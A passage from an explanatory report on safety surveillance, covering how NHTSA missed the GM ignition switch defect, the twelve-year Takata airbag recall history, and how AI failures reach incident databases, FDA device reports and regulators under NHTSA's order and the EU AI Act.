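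A senior NHTSA official who had missed the meeting called the proposal "one we want to jump on", because people had died. The division chief assigned the screener to watch for further cases. The screener left the agency in 2008, and the chief did not reassign the task.

Another screener considered reviving the proposal in 2010, but he dropped the idea after the airbag investigator found that the complaint rate was falling. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints, fourth for reported deaths and second for injuries. Consumer complaints were a poor guide to deaths because people who die in a crash cannot file them. But their families' lawyers often write to the manufacturer, and about 90 of GM's 2,000 death and injury reports mentioned a death, compared with only three of the 9,266 complaints.

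More evidence went unread after GM changed to a newer word-processing format in the spring of 2012. NHTSA's filtering program couldn't open the files, and staff did not notice until after the recall. By then, GM had sent 13 field reports about Cobalt airbags that may have been related to the ignition switch, and NHTSA's staff had read one of them.

In 2013 NHTSA began requiring screeners to write notes on the complaints they reviewed. From then until the recall, it received 926 complaints about the affected models. The first reader forwarded 27 (3%) to specialists, far below his usual 10%. He may have mistaken complaints about stalling for ordinary engine trouble. Eleven of the 27 mentioned front airbags that had not deployed, and the specialists dismissed them as showing minimal hazard or no actionable trend.

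### What GM knew

GM had much better information than NHTSA. Its engineers knew by 2005 that the keys turned too easily, but they rejected repairs as too slow and expensive. They treated stalling as an inconvenience rather than a danger. In 2006 one of them approved a stiffer switch without giving it a new part number. Colleagues who later tried to explain why airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones had no record that the part had changed.

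Lance Cooper, a lawyer from Georgia, exposed the problem. He sued GM on behalf of the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt, obtained thousands of internal documents and questioned the company's engineers under oath. An engineer working on the case compared old and new switches and found the difference. GM recalled about 800,000 cars in February 2014 and soon extended the recall to more than 2.5 million.

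GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths, counting only frontal crashes in which the airbags had not deployed. When two young women died in the same Cobalt, GM counted the one in the front seat but not the one in the back, whom a front airbag could not have saved. Reuters searched federal records of road deaths and found 74 deaths in similar crashes. GM's compensation fund eventually paid for 124 deaths, although it rejected more than 90% of the claims it received.

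The figure of 124 may be too low, because some victims' families went to court instead of applying to the fund. It may also be too high, because the fund did not require scientific proof of what caused each crash. The gap between 13 and 124 shows how much a count can depend on the *case definition*, even when everyone agrees what the defect is.

A lawyer whom GM hired to investigate found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, however, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect to its regulator from about the spring of 2012 until February 2014, and it forfeited $900 million.

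### Why NHTSA did not make the connection

The defect was too rare to show up in the total number of deaths. If 2.6 million cars were in use for an average of seven years each, 124 deaths come to

$$\frac{124}{2{,}600{,}000 \times 7} \approx 6.8 \text{ per million vehicle-years}$$

About 33,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, or roughly 125 for every million of the country's approximately 265 million vehicles. The switch would therefore have added only about 5% to the average rate.

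Airbag complaints alone were not much clearer evidence. Manufacturers design front airbags not to deploy in many crashes, and owners often complain when the airbags stay closed, so every model has some of these complaints. Engines also stall for many reasons. But a crash in which the key is in the accessory position and the airbags don't deploy should be extremely rare in a sound car, because nobody normally drives with the key there. As with blood clots and low platelets, the combination was far more informative than either event alone.

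By early 2010 NHTSA's crash investigators had examined three fatal crashes of 2005 Cobalts with this combination, one each in 2005, 2006 and 2009. These cases were ample reason to inspect the switch and demand GM's records, though they would not have proved how many cars were defective.

NHTSA's screeners specialised in particular vehicle systems, which made it harder to connect the cases. One screener who read the report on the 2009 crash told the auditors he would have noted only problems with the engine, power train or speed control. Three screeners responsible for airbags had no training in them. Officials said they had not understood the safety consequences of the switch defect before the recall.

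Officials also told Congress that they had expected the airbags to keep working for up to 60 seconds after an engine stalled. GM later said the limit was 150 milliseconds. The trooper's explanation would have looked wrong to anyone who believed the 60-second figure.

David Friedman, NHTSA's acting head, told Congress that GM had withheld critical information that could have led to a recall years earlier. GM's later admission supports his claim for the two years before the recall. The claim excuses NHTSA less for 2007, when the agency already had the trooper's report. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have.

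They also had the advantage of knowing which part had failed. In its reply, NHTSA pointed out that eight screeners, four data analysts and 16 investigators had received 1,617,245 records over a decade. That is about 57 records per working day for each screener and analyst, and with so many records, almost any defect would have a few documents that pointed to it. But in 2007 staff had read the relevant documents and discussed the deaths. NHTSA's greater failure was not opening an investigation then, because an investigation would have made it much easier to question GM.

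### What changed after 2015

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations in 2015. It also defended its record, citing 1,060 investigations that led to 1,889 recalls over ten years. It promised to look for cases where a problem in one vehicle system disables another, and to have crash investigators at every panel meeting. Insurance Journal (2015) reported in the month of the audit that the agency's leaders were pressing Congress for stronger enforcement powers and more funding, including an extra $20 million.

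The most relevant change came in 2016, when NHTSA began to reorganise its investigators by manufacturer instead of by vehicle system. The same team could now see both the stalling and the airbag complaints about a Cobalt. Teams also cover suppliers, which matters when several carmakers buy the same faulty part, as they did with Takata's airbags.

*NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis* (2023), a later audit by the inspector general's office, found that the defects office had grown from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021. In 2019 the defects office judged that 32,482 of 75,267 complaints, or 43%, needed further substantive review. This may not be the same measure as the 10% in the earlier audit, but the gap is large enough to suggest that staff were setting aside fewer complaints without further review.

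Investigations were still slow. Of the 35 that the auditors sampled from 2018, 2019 and 2021, 33 missed their time targets. Preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. The average for 2021 was 296 days, but four of the eight investigations sampled from that year had not finished, so the apparent improvement may not be real.

Screeners now rated each possible defect by frequency and severity, with red for the most serious. NHTSA did not have to investigate those rated red. The office also scored current issues to rank them, but 74 of the 182 that the auditors checked had no score. The auditors then followed ten issues with the highest scores. More than eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of them, including three rated red.

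NHTSA also kept poor records of its conversations with manufacturers. In one case it decided against an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember the discussion.

NHTSA replied that missing documents and missed deadlines did not prove that its safety work was inadequate. It said that it often secures a repair long before it closes an investigation, and may keep the investigation open to check the manufacturer's work. This is a fair objection to judging the agency by how long its investigations stay open, but it does not explain why serious issues waited months for a decision on whether to investigate. NHTSA rejected a proposed standard procedure for negotiating with manufacturers because it wanted to keep its flexibility, but it agreed to document the outcomes.

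NHTSA's computer systems improved more gradually. By September 2022 a new database held the records that staff use before they open an investigation, but staff still had to log into the old one for investigations and recalls. NHTSA aimed to combine everything by 2025.

NHTSA's staff fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The agency had about 600 employees before it expanded under President Biden, by the estimate in Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency that regulates Elon Musk's Tesla*. The administration requested a 6.8% cut to NHTSA's budget for 2026, and Congress gave the agency $23 million less than requested.

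These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many people screen complaints. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said his department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025). The law firm Foley & Lardner counted more than 30 investigations that NHTSA opened or upgraded between January and November 2025, which does not suggest a collapse in enforcement. But the number of new investigations had stayed almost constant while the defects office grew from 54 people to 88, so that number may be just as slow to change when the office loses staff.

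## The Takata airbag ruptures and recalls

Some airbags made by Takata, a Japanese supplier, burst their metal housings in crashes and threw fragments at the people in the car. The faulty part was obvious, unlike in the ignition switch case, where NHTSA had the symptoms but failed to find the part causing them. It was harder to tell which other airbags would burst. Takata, the carmakers and NHTSA got this wrong for years, and Takata did not admit a nationwide defect until May 2015, twelve years after the first known rupture.

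NHTSA attributes 28 American deaths and at least 400 injuries to these airbags, according to El Cronista's *Takata recall warning*. About 67 million of them are under recall in the United States.

### How an inflator bursts

The inflator, a steel canister of solid propellant, is the part that fails. In a crash, an electrical signal ignites the propellant, which gives off enough gas to fill the airbag in a fraction of a second. In June 2000 Takata began producing inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. Takata's American subsidiary, TK Holdings (2016), wrote in a history of the defect ordered by NHTSA that the company chose the new propellant because it was less toxic than the alternatives and produced gas more efficiently, so inflators could be smaller and lighter. The inflators were also cheaper, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce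 Committee's minority staff.

Takata pressed its ammonium nitrate propellant into wafers, whose surface area and density control how fast they burn. Ammonium nitrate readily absorbs water. Over years in a hot, humid climate, moisture seeps into the inflator, and daily temperature swings help drive it into the wafers, which swell and become porous. The pores expose more surface to the flame, so the propellant burns too fast and the pressure bursts the inflator's canister. The car's owner cannot notice any of this beforehand.

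Takata later made inflators with a drying agent. All known American deaths involved inflators without one, according to *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026).

### How rare the ruptures were

*Supplemental Statement for the Record* (Borris, 2015), by NHTSA's acting head of enforcement, states that the agency knew of 89 ruptures of driver inflators and 32 of passenger inflators by 20 October 2015. *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures*, a U.S. House of Representatives timeline for a committee hearing, records that Takata had by then declared 17.6 million driver inflators and 16.2 million passenger inflators in American vehicles defective. That is about five ruptures per million driver inflators and two per million passenger inflators. Seven people had died in the United States, all from driver inflators, which is 0.4 deaths per million driver inflators.

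But most airbags never deploy, and an inflator normally bursts only when its airbag does. For someone in a crash, the relevant exposure is therefore the number of deployments. GM estimated that number for 5.9 million of its pickup trucks and SUVs, which it wanted NHTSA to exempt from the recall. According to NHTSA's *General Motors LLC, Denial of Consolidated Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Defect* (2020), GM's figure was 66,894 passenger airbag deployments, or about one for every 88 vehicles. If the same share of the 16.2 million passenger inflators had deployed by October 2015, the rate of ruptures per deployment would be

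$$\frac{32}{16{,}200{,}000/88} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}800}$$

The same calculation gives about one rupture in 2,200 deployments for driver inflators. This rate is probably too high, because driver airbags deploy more often than passenger airbags. Both rates are also rough because NHTSA's count may include ruptures abroad and probably misses some in the United States. Still, although one driver inflator in 200,000 was known to have ruptured, the risk to a driver whose airbag deployed was perhaps one in a few thousand.

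In the United States, about 8% of the driver airbag ruptures killed someone, while none of the 32 passenger airbag ruptures did. If passenger ruptures were as deadly as driver ruptures, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no deaths in 32. Passenger ruptures may therefore be less dangerous, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

The averages also hide enormous differences between inflators. NHTSA warned in 2016 that in some Honda and Acura cars from 2001 to 2003, as many as half of the inflators might rupture in a deployment. At the other extreme, no rupture was known among GM's 66,894 deployments. A contractor's computer model for GM shows how much heat matters. It gave these risks per deployment for two types of GM inflator after 30 years in the harshest conditions:

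| Peak temperature inside the vehicle | Type YD | Type YP |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60°C | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 65°C | 1 in 115 | 1 in 8 |
| Above 65°C | 2 in 3 | 99 in 100 |

GM said all its trucks belonged in the first row because of their large cabins and heat-absorbing glass. The model's reassuring result therefore depends on a difference of a few degrees. But the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, interpreted GM's charts in its *Comment on GM 4th Petition for Inconsequentiality* (2019) as showing that at least one in 1,000 inflators would fail within 16 years for type YP and 22 years for type YD.

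### Recalls that kept proving too small

The first known rupture occurred in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003. Takata concluded that the inflator had probably contained too much propellant. That may be right, since the inflator was only 17 months old and had little time to degrade.

In May 2004 another inflator ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama. Takata learned of it a year later and could not recover the inflator. It had only a few photographs, and tentatively concluded from them that this case was also an anomaly. Honda had told NHTSA about the incident in an early warning report, one of 245 that year about incidents with injuries or deaths.

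Takata learned of three more ruptures in Hondas in 2007, and a fourth followed in 2008. It had made all four inflators between the end of October and the beginning of December 2000, and it blamed mishandled propellant. In November 2008 Honda recalled 3,940 cars, the first of a series of recalls:

| Recall | US vehicles | What Takata or the carmaker thought was wrong | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
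| November 2008 | 3,940 | Mishandled propellant during six weeks in autumn 2000 | Two more ruptures in spring 2009, one of them fatal |
| Mid-2009 | 440,000 | Propellant pressed too weakly until February 2001 | Some propellant made later was also too weak |
| February 2010 | 379,000 | All propellant from one machine, the Stokes press | Spare parts might contain it |
| April 2011 | 833,277 | About 2,400 spare parts that Honda could not trace | Another rupture outside the recall |
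| December 2011 | 273,419 | Records that may have confused two presses | Passenger inflators ruptured as well |
| April and May 2013 | About 1.9 million | Passenger inflators: a quality check switched off, and propellant left in damp air over weekends | New ruptures in Florida and Puerto Rico |

The vehicle counts come from the House timeline, and some cars appear in more than one recall. Until 2013, every recalled car in the table was a Honda or an Acura, Honda's luxury brand.

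NHTSA opened a query in November 2009 to check whether Honda had recalled the right cars. Takata blamed the Stokes press and said it had supplied the affected inflators only to Honda. On 24 December a rupture killed a driver in Virginia. Honda expanded the recall in February 2010 to cover everything from the Stokes press, and NHTSA closed the query in May.

During that query, Takata told NHTSA that it had used propellant of the same chemistry in more than 100 million inflators. DOT OIG's audit, *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), found that NHTSA still did not check whether other carmakers had the defective inflators, although its procedures required it to. NHTSA's lawyers told the auditors that the agency had no reason to doubt Takata's account until it received new information, such as reports that more inflators had exploded.

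In August 2013 NHTSA received a complaint about an inflator that had exploded in a car not covered by existing recalls. The driver had lost the sight in one eye and needed 100 stitches in his nose. In October the employee who had reviewed the complaint recommended "continued surveillance" instead of an investigation. By April 2014 NHTSA had two more owner complaints about ruptures outside the recalls. In May Takata confirmed all three ruptures and disclosed three more. All six vehicles had always been driven in Florida or Puerto Rico. NHTSA did not open an investigation until 11 June, and it still wrote in its opening summary that the injuries "appeared to be minor".

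Carmakers first replaced inflators only in the most humid regions. In August 2014, a driver inflator ruptured in a Ford Mustang in North Carolina, outside those regions, and in November NHTSA asked Takata to declare driver inflators defective nationwide. Takata refused, saying the data did not support this. In February 2015 NHTSA began fining the company $14,000 a day for failing to answer its questions fully. On 18 May Takata agreed to cooperate and declared 33.8 million inflators defective nationwide.

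### Why it took twelve years

By the end of 2008, Takata and Honda knew of only six ruptures and had dismissed two of them as anomalies. Takata tested about 42 inflators from the field in 2007 and found nothing wrong. If one in 2,200 had been ready to burst, a sample of that size would have had only a 2% chance of including one. Takata would have needed about 6,600 inflators for a 95% chance. Even if one in 20 had been ready to burst, there would have been a 12% chance that all 42 passed.

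Ruptures can also be hard to recognise. When a driver in Orlando died of neck wounds after a crash in 2014, police at first suspected a stabbing. Honda had also left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its early warning reports. But a lack of cases can't explain the whole delay, because the Senate staff counted nine alleged ruptures in 2009, two of them fatal, and another 18 in 2013.

Wrong theories about the cause did more damage after 2009. Each one blamed a mistake in a particular factory over a particular period, which was plausible because the first Honda inflators to burst had all come from the first months of production. But those inflators were also the oldest, so they would have burst first if age were the cause. The surest way to tell these explanations apart was to see what happened when later inflators reached the same age, and that test ended up taking place in cars with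 drivers and passengers inside.

The theories had some basis, since NHTSA still believed in 2015 that manufacturing problems had caused some of the early ruptures. Their main fault was giving carmakers a reason to leave every other inflator in place. A rupture outside a recall should have counted heavily against the theory behind that recall, but Takata usually adjusted the theory just enough to cover the new case.

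The role of climate was visible by April 2013. Borris lists six American ruptures of passenger inflators by then: four in Puerto Rico, one in Florida and one in Maryland, in a car that had been in Florida for most of its use. Only about 7% of Americans lived in Florida or Puerto Rico, so the chance that all six cars would have a history there by coincidence was less than one in a million. The Senate staff put only four of the six ruptures in the United States and two in Japan, but four out of four would still be very unlikely by chance.

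Ruptures of driver-side inflators were more scattered, with early ones in Arizona and California, which made the pattern less obvious. But in May 2013 the consultancy BakerRisk calculated that significant moisture could enter passenger inflators over long periods of heat and humidity. Carmakers did not begin regional replacements until thirteen months later.

Takata also deceived its customers. In January 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers falsified test data from 2000 onward. It agreed to pay $1 billion, most of it to the carmakers, and declared bankruptcy that June. TK Holdings had already admitted that some of the original inflators failed carmakers' tests in 2000, and that a few ruptured. The final reports to customers omitted the failures or contained altered results.

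Takata falsified test results for years, according to a 2016 follow-up by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. In 2005 an engineer, Bob Schubert, listed eight changes to the test reports on one type of inflator. A 2010 presentation, made after the first American deaths, showed that Takata had sent Honda false results for an experimental inflator that never went into production.

Takata denied that the false data had anything to do with the ruptures. Its argument has some merit, because the carmakers' tests did not simulate years of heat and humidity. An inflator could have passed them without any false data and still burst ten years later. But if carmakers had known about the ruptures in 2000, they could have rejected the design or tested it much harder. Honda and NHTSA would also have had good reason to distrust Takata's explanations in 2009.

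There is some evidence that false records directly narrowed a recall. In March 2013 Takata asked one of its directors to meet a carmaker and explain which vehicles a recall covered. He refused, and wrote in his private notes that the basis for limiting the recall was "a blatant misrepresentation of the production records". A senior colleague told him that somebody else would go. These are one man's notes, but he worked in the part of Takata that made the inflators, and he reported his concerns to two of its vice presidents.

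### Testing inflators before they hurt anyone

From 2014, carmakers collected inflators from vehicles in humid regions so that engineers could test them for defects in a laboratory without waiting for injuries. By July 2018, Takata's master file contained the results of more than 387,000 tests or inspections.

An inflator can provide useful evidence even if it doesn't burst. Engineers can use a CT scanner to measure how much its wafers have swollen, then compare the swelling with that of wafers in inflators that later ruptured in tests. GM drew a curve for each group and treated the overlap between the curves as the probability of a rupture. This method can reveal growing danger while the number of ruptures is still zero, if swelling is a good predictor of which inflators will burst.

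GM's petition shows how much room for argument remained even after all this testing. Takata had fired more than 4,200 inflators returned from GM's trucks without a rupture. By the 3/n rule for trials with no cases, that result puts an upper limit of about one in 1,400 on the average risk. The 66,894 deployments on the road lower that limit to about one in 22,000, if GM was right that none had ruptured. At the rough average of one in 5,800 for passenger inflators, those deployments should have produced about 12 ruptures, so GM's inflators did seem safer than most.

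But that evidence covered trucks no more than about twelve years old, and the danger increases with age. GM therefore hired Orbital ATK, an aerospace company, to age inflators artificially. Orbital ATK put specially built inflators through 1,960 four-hour temperature cycles, which GM equated with 35 years of use, or 56 cycles a year. None of GM's types ruptured, even with twice the highest moisture level ever measured in one of its returned inflators. A similar type from another car did rupture, and GM's statisticians put the odds of such a difference by chance at 1 in 499 billion. That figure does not account for the possibility that 56 cycles are milder than a year in a parked truck in Miami, in which case the test simulated less than 35 years of use there. In a smaller ageing test that GM ran itself, no inflator ruptured, but the wafers in all of them grew.

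NHTSA rejected the petition in November 2020. Its expert, Harold Blomquist, concluded that many of the features GM considered special were also present in inflators that had ruptured. NHTSA also rejected the argument that a defect is unimportant if it will harm few people, because it considers what happens to a person who does experience the failure. GM had estimated the lifetime risk of a rupture with somebody in the passenger seat at no more than one in 3.4 million for its worse inflator type, which would mean one or two ruptures in the whole fleet. Under NHTSA's standard, even a risk that low did not exempt GM from a recall.

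In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.1 million American vehicles whose inflators did contain a drying agent. None had ruptured. NHTSA said the companies had acted on early evidence of degradation from laboratory analysis and computer simulations. Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered 3,940 cars and came only after several people had been injured.

### Replacing the inflators

Many of the affected cars went unrepaired long after they had been identified. In January 2010 a NHTSA official noted that a Honda recall was only 20% complete after a year and recommended a second letter to owners. The inspector general's auditors found no evidence that NHTSA acted on the recommendation. Of 32 Takata recalls that began before the 2015 agreement, 26 were less than 30% complete after nine months. Of the 24 that the auditors could assess after 18 months, 22 were less than 65% complete.

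Congress had ordered the audit because of Takata, and the auditors found serious gaps in how NHTSA oversaw recalls. Carmakers had left out 85 of 249 required details about which vehicles their Takata recalls covered, and NHTSA's staff pointed out only nine of the omissions. From May 2015 to February 2017, while the Takata recalls were expanding, nobody at the agency was checking whether parts recalled by one carmaker were also in other companies' cars. NHTSA also did not verify the repair figures carmakers sent. The auditors accepted that better procedures would not have prevented the defect, but thought such procedures might have revealed its full extent sooner. NHTSA agreed fully with three of their six recommendations and partly with the other three.

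From late 2015, NHTSA coordinated the repairs itself. Replacement parts were scarce, so it gave priority to the oldest vehicles in the hottest and most humid states. An independent monitor collected progress reports every two weeks. According to Axios (2020), dealers had replaced 36 million airbags by January 2020 and 15.9 million remained, a completion rate of 69%.

Progress since then has been slower. The vehicle-history company Carfax counted 6.4 million unrepaired vehicles in May 2024 (CollisionWeek, 2024). CARFAX's *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026) still put the figure at more than five million. Cox (2026), a campaigner on the issue, attributes a figure of more than six million to NHTSA in the press release *Drivers Urged to Exercise Caution This Thanksgiving*. The Carfax count is probably the better guide, because the company has published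 it repeatedly.

Many of the cars still unrepaired are old and have changed hands several times. Honda told Carrier Management (2024) that it had replaced or accounted for more than 95% of its recalled inflators, but there are still owners it cannot find or persuade. Honda made more than 300 attempts to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord recalled in 2011. The car was never repaired, and its driver died in a crash in Kentucky in 2022, as Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) reported.

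Stronger warnings have not always worked. NHTSA described a death in a 2006 Ford Ranger that was already under a "do not drive" warning. In February 2026, Fiat Chrysler extended such a warning to all of its about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles.

Deaths can also take years to be added to the toll. It last rose, from 27 to 28, in September 2024, when NHTSA confirmed the death of a driver in Alabama in 2018. More injuries are likely, because the remaining inflators are still ageing. The trust that compensates Takata's victims expects well over 100 further claims in the next five years, according to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads*. In December its trustee, Eric Green, asked state authorities to refuse to renew a car's registration until a dealer has replaced the airbag.

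## Reports of AI failures to public databases and regulators

Most public records of AI failures start with journalists' reporting, unlike reports of drug side effects. Two older reporting systems, one for medical devices and one for cars, also cover some products that contain AI. Newer laws require AI developers to report certain serious incidents.

### Databases built from the news

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news story or other public document through a web form. Editors then decide whether it describes an incident, which can be any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred.

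Sean McGregor, the database's founder, modeled it on aviation safety. Air accident investigators examine the wreckage and publish their findings, but the database's editors have only what reporters learned. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites several critics who say press reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same mistake. Since 2023 the editors have tried to fill this gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

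On 10 March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, based on 4,743 reports. By 21 September 2026 its highest incident number was 1,697 and its highest report number was 7,977. Some numbers may have no entry, so the actual totals could be lower. The database therefore added at most about nine incidents a week, for all AI systems in the world. By the earlier estimate, ChatGPT alone would have about 12,000 one-in-a-million failures a week. Even if every new incident were one of these failures, the database would contain fewer than one in a thousand of them.

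The newest entries in the database that September covered different kinds of harm. In one, an AI medical scribe, a program that writes up consultations, had added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's record. In another, a man who stabbed three children in Zurich had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Two more concerned American police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women they knew, and one of these was based on a television station's story from October 2022. Of these entries, only the scribe's error is the kind of harm drug regulators look for, an unexpected failure in ordinary use. It reached the database because the patient told her story to a broadcaster.

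The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news from around the world, selects articles that seem to describe harm from AI, and groups those about the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. It has thousands of entries, but the total depends partly on how well the software recognises that two articles describe the same event. The OECD therefore doesn't rely on volunteers to submit stories, but the software cannot find a failure that no news outlet covered.

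Neither collection can yield a failure rate, because neither records how much people use each system. Suppose one chatbot has ten entries and another has five. If the first handles four times as many conversations, it has half as many entries per conversation as the second. Even with good usage figures, the comparison would still depend on how often the press covers each company's failures. A rise in entries may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that more news outlets cover it.

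Drug regulators use disproportionality analysis to work around missing exposure data, but the method works poorly with news stories because reporters favor unusual events and famous companies. Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original purpose and use it to study how companies and legislators respond to harm. The bias matters less for that kind of study, although they warn that the patterns they found may not hold for AI incidents in general.

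### AI in FDA's device reports

Medical device manufacturers must tell FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties. FDA had authorised 950 devices with AI functions by August 2024, so its device database, MAUDE, is a test of how well an older system handles AI.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 AI/ML medical devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, and most of the reports on it describe misidentifications. The other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, and the main complaint about it is wrong readings.

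According to the paper, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This doesn't fit the paper's breakdown by product type. The four largest types account for 776 reports, or 82%, so four devices can't account for more than that if each belongs to one type. The reports are concentrated, but perhaps no more than those on devices without AI.

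The reports often lack basic facts:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the paper's counts for that field come to 610 of 943 reports, or 65%. Either way, reports on AI devices have worse gaps than reports on other devices, and those gaps also matter more. A model trained on patients in one hospital may perform badly in another, and nobody can find that pattern in reports that don't include a location.

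The details of several reports changed what they seemed to show about the device. Both deaths in the data were of glucose meter users, but according to the reports, the device was not involved in either. Another user had blamed the meter for a result from an expired test strip. A heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient was counted as an injury from the device, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst. A system for monitoring heart patients had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert. Babic and colleagues warn that nobody can rank these products by safety, since FDA doesn't know how often people use them. The makers with the most reports may also just be the most diligent about reporting.

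The paper's most important objection is that even complete reports would miss errors that show up only across many cases. Suppose a diagnostic program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The program is clearly wrong, but a doctor with one healthy patient has nothing to report, because one in five such patients would be healthy even if the 80% estimate were right. Finding the error requires collecting the predictions and outcomes for the whole group. The heart attacks caused by rofecoxib were hard to notice for a similar reason.

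Recalls also suggest that FDA's reports miss faults. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices that FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Companies had recalled 5.8% of these devices, but only 5.2% had adverse event reports, so at least a few of the recalled devices had no such report. Their makers presumably found the fault in some other way.

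FDA's codes don't help much in finding AI faults either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into the 27 top-level categories of an international coding system. A single category covers all software problems, whether in ordinary programs or AI systems. NHTSA's 24 codes for early warning reports made the ignition switch defect hard to find in the same way.

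### Crashes of automated cars

NHTSA's *Standing General Order*, issued in June 2021, is closer to what a regulator would need for AI. It required carmakers and operators to report crashes of self-driving cars and of cars with driver assistance that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver stays responsible. For driver assistance, a crash had to be reported if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, the car was towed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies had one day to send a first report. The threshold for self-driving cars was much lower, and their operators also had to report minor crashes every month.

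NHTSA didn't ask companies to decide whether the software had caused the crash, so the agency didn't have to rely on a maker's opinion of its own product. FDA's rule for vaccine reports follows the same principle.

The order has the same weakness as MAUDE, because companies did not have to report how many miles their systems had driven. In the first ten months, carmakers reported 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them (70%) in Teslas. But Tesla had a very large number of equipped cars on the road, and those cars send crash data to the company automatically. Other carmakers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers not to use the totals to compare companies.

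Companies also had to report honestly and promptly. In October 2023 a self-driving car from Cruise, a GM subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025 NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

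An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also removed the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and minor self-driving crashes with damage below $1,000. The change spares companies a lot of paperwork on minor crashes, but a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 is no longer evidence that the cars became safer.

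Minor crashes had helped expose a defect the year before. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after 22 reports of collisions and odd driving. Some reports had come in under the order and others from elsewhere, including videos posted by the public. Several cars had driven into gates or chains that a competent driver would have seen. Waymo eventually counted 16 collisions like these, none of which injured anyone, and in May 2025 it recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles. It had already installed a corrected version.

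Waymo says it had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024, so the 16 collisions work out to about one every three million miles. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 240 years to cover that distance. The order helped reveal such a rare fault because it covered crashes without injuries and because gates are easy to recognise in a report. Under the 2025 amendment, Waymo might not have had to report a collision that only scratched the paint.

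### What AI developers must report by law

Laws on AI incidents set a much higher threshold for reporting than NHTSA's order. By July 2025, only China and the EU had required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires such reports.

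Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed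 an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Article 73 covers a different group, the providers of "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit and gas supply. They usually have fifteen days to report, but ten if somebody has died and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. Older commentary gives August 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, its duties have in effect been postponed too.

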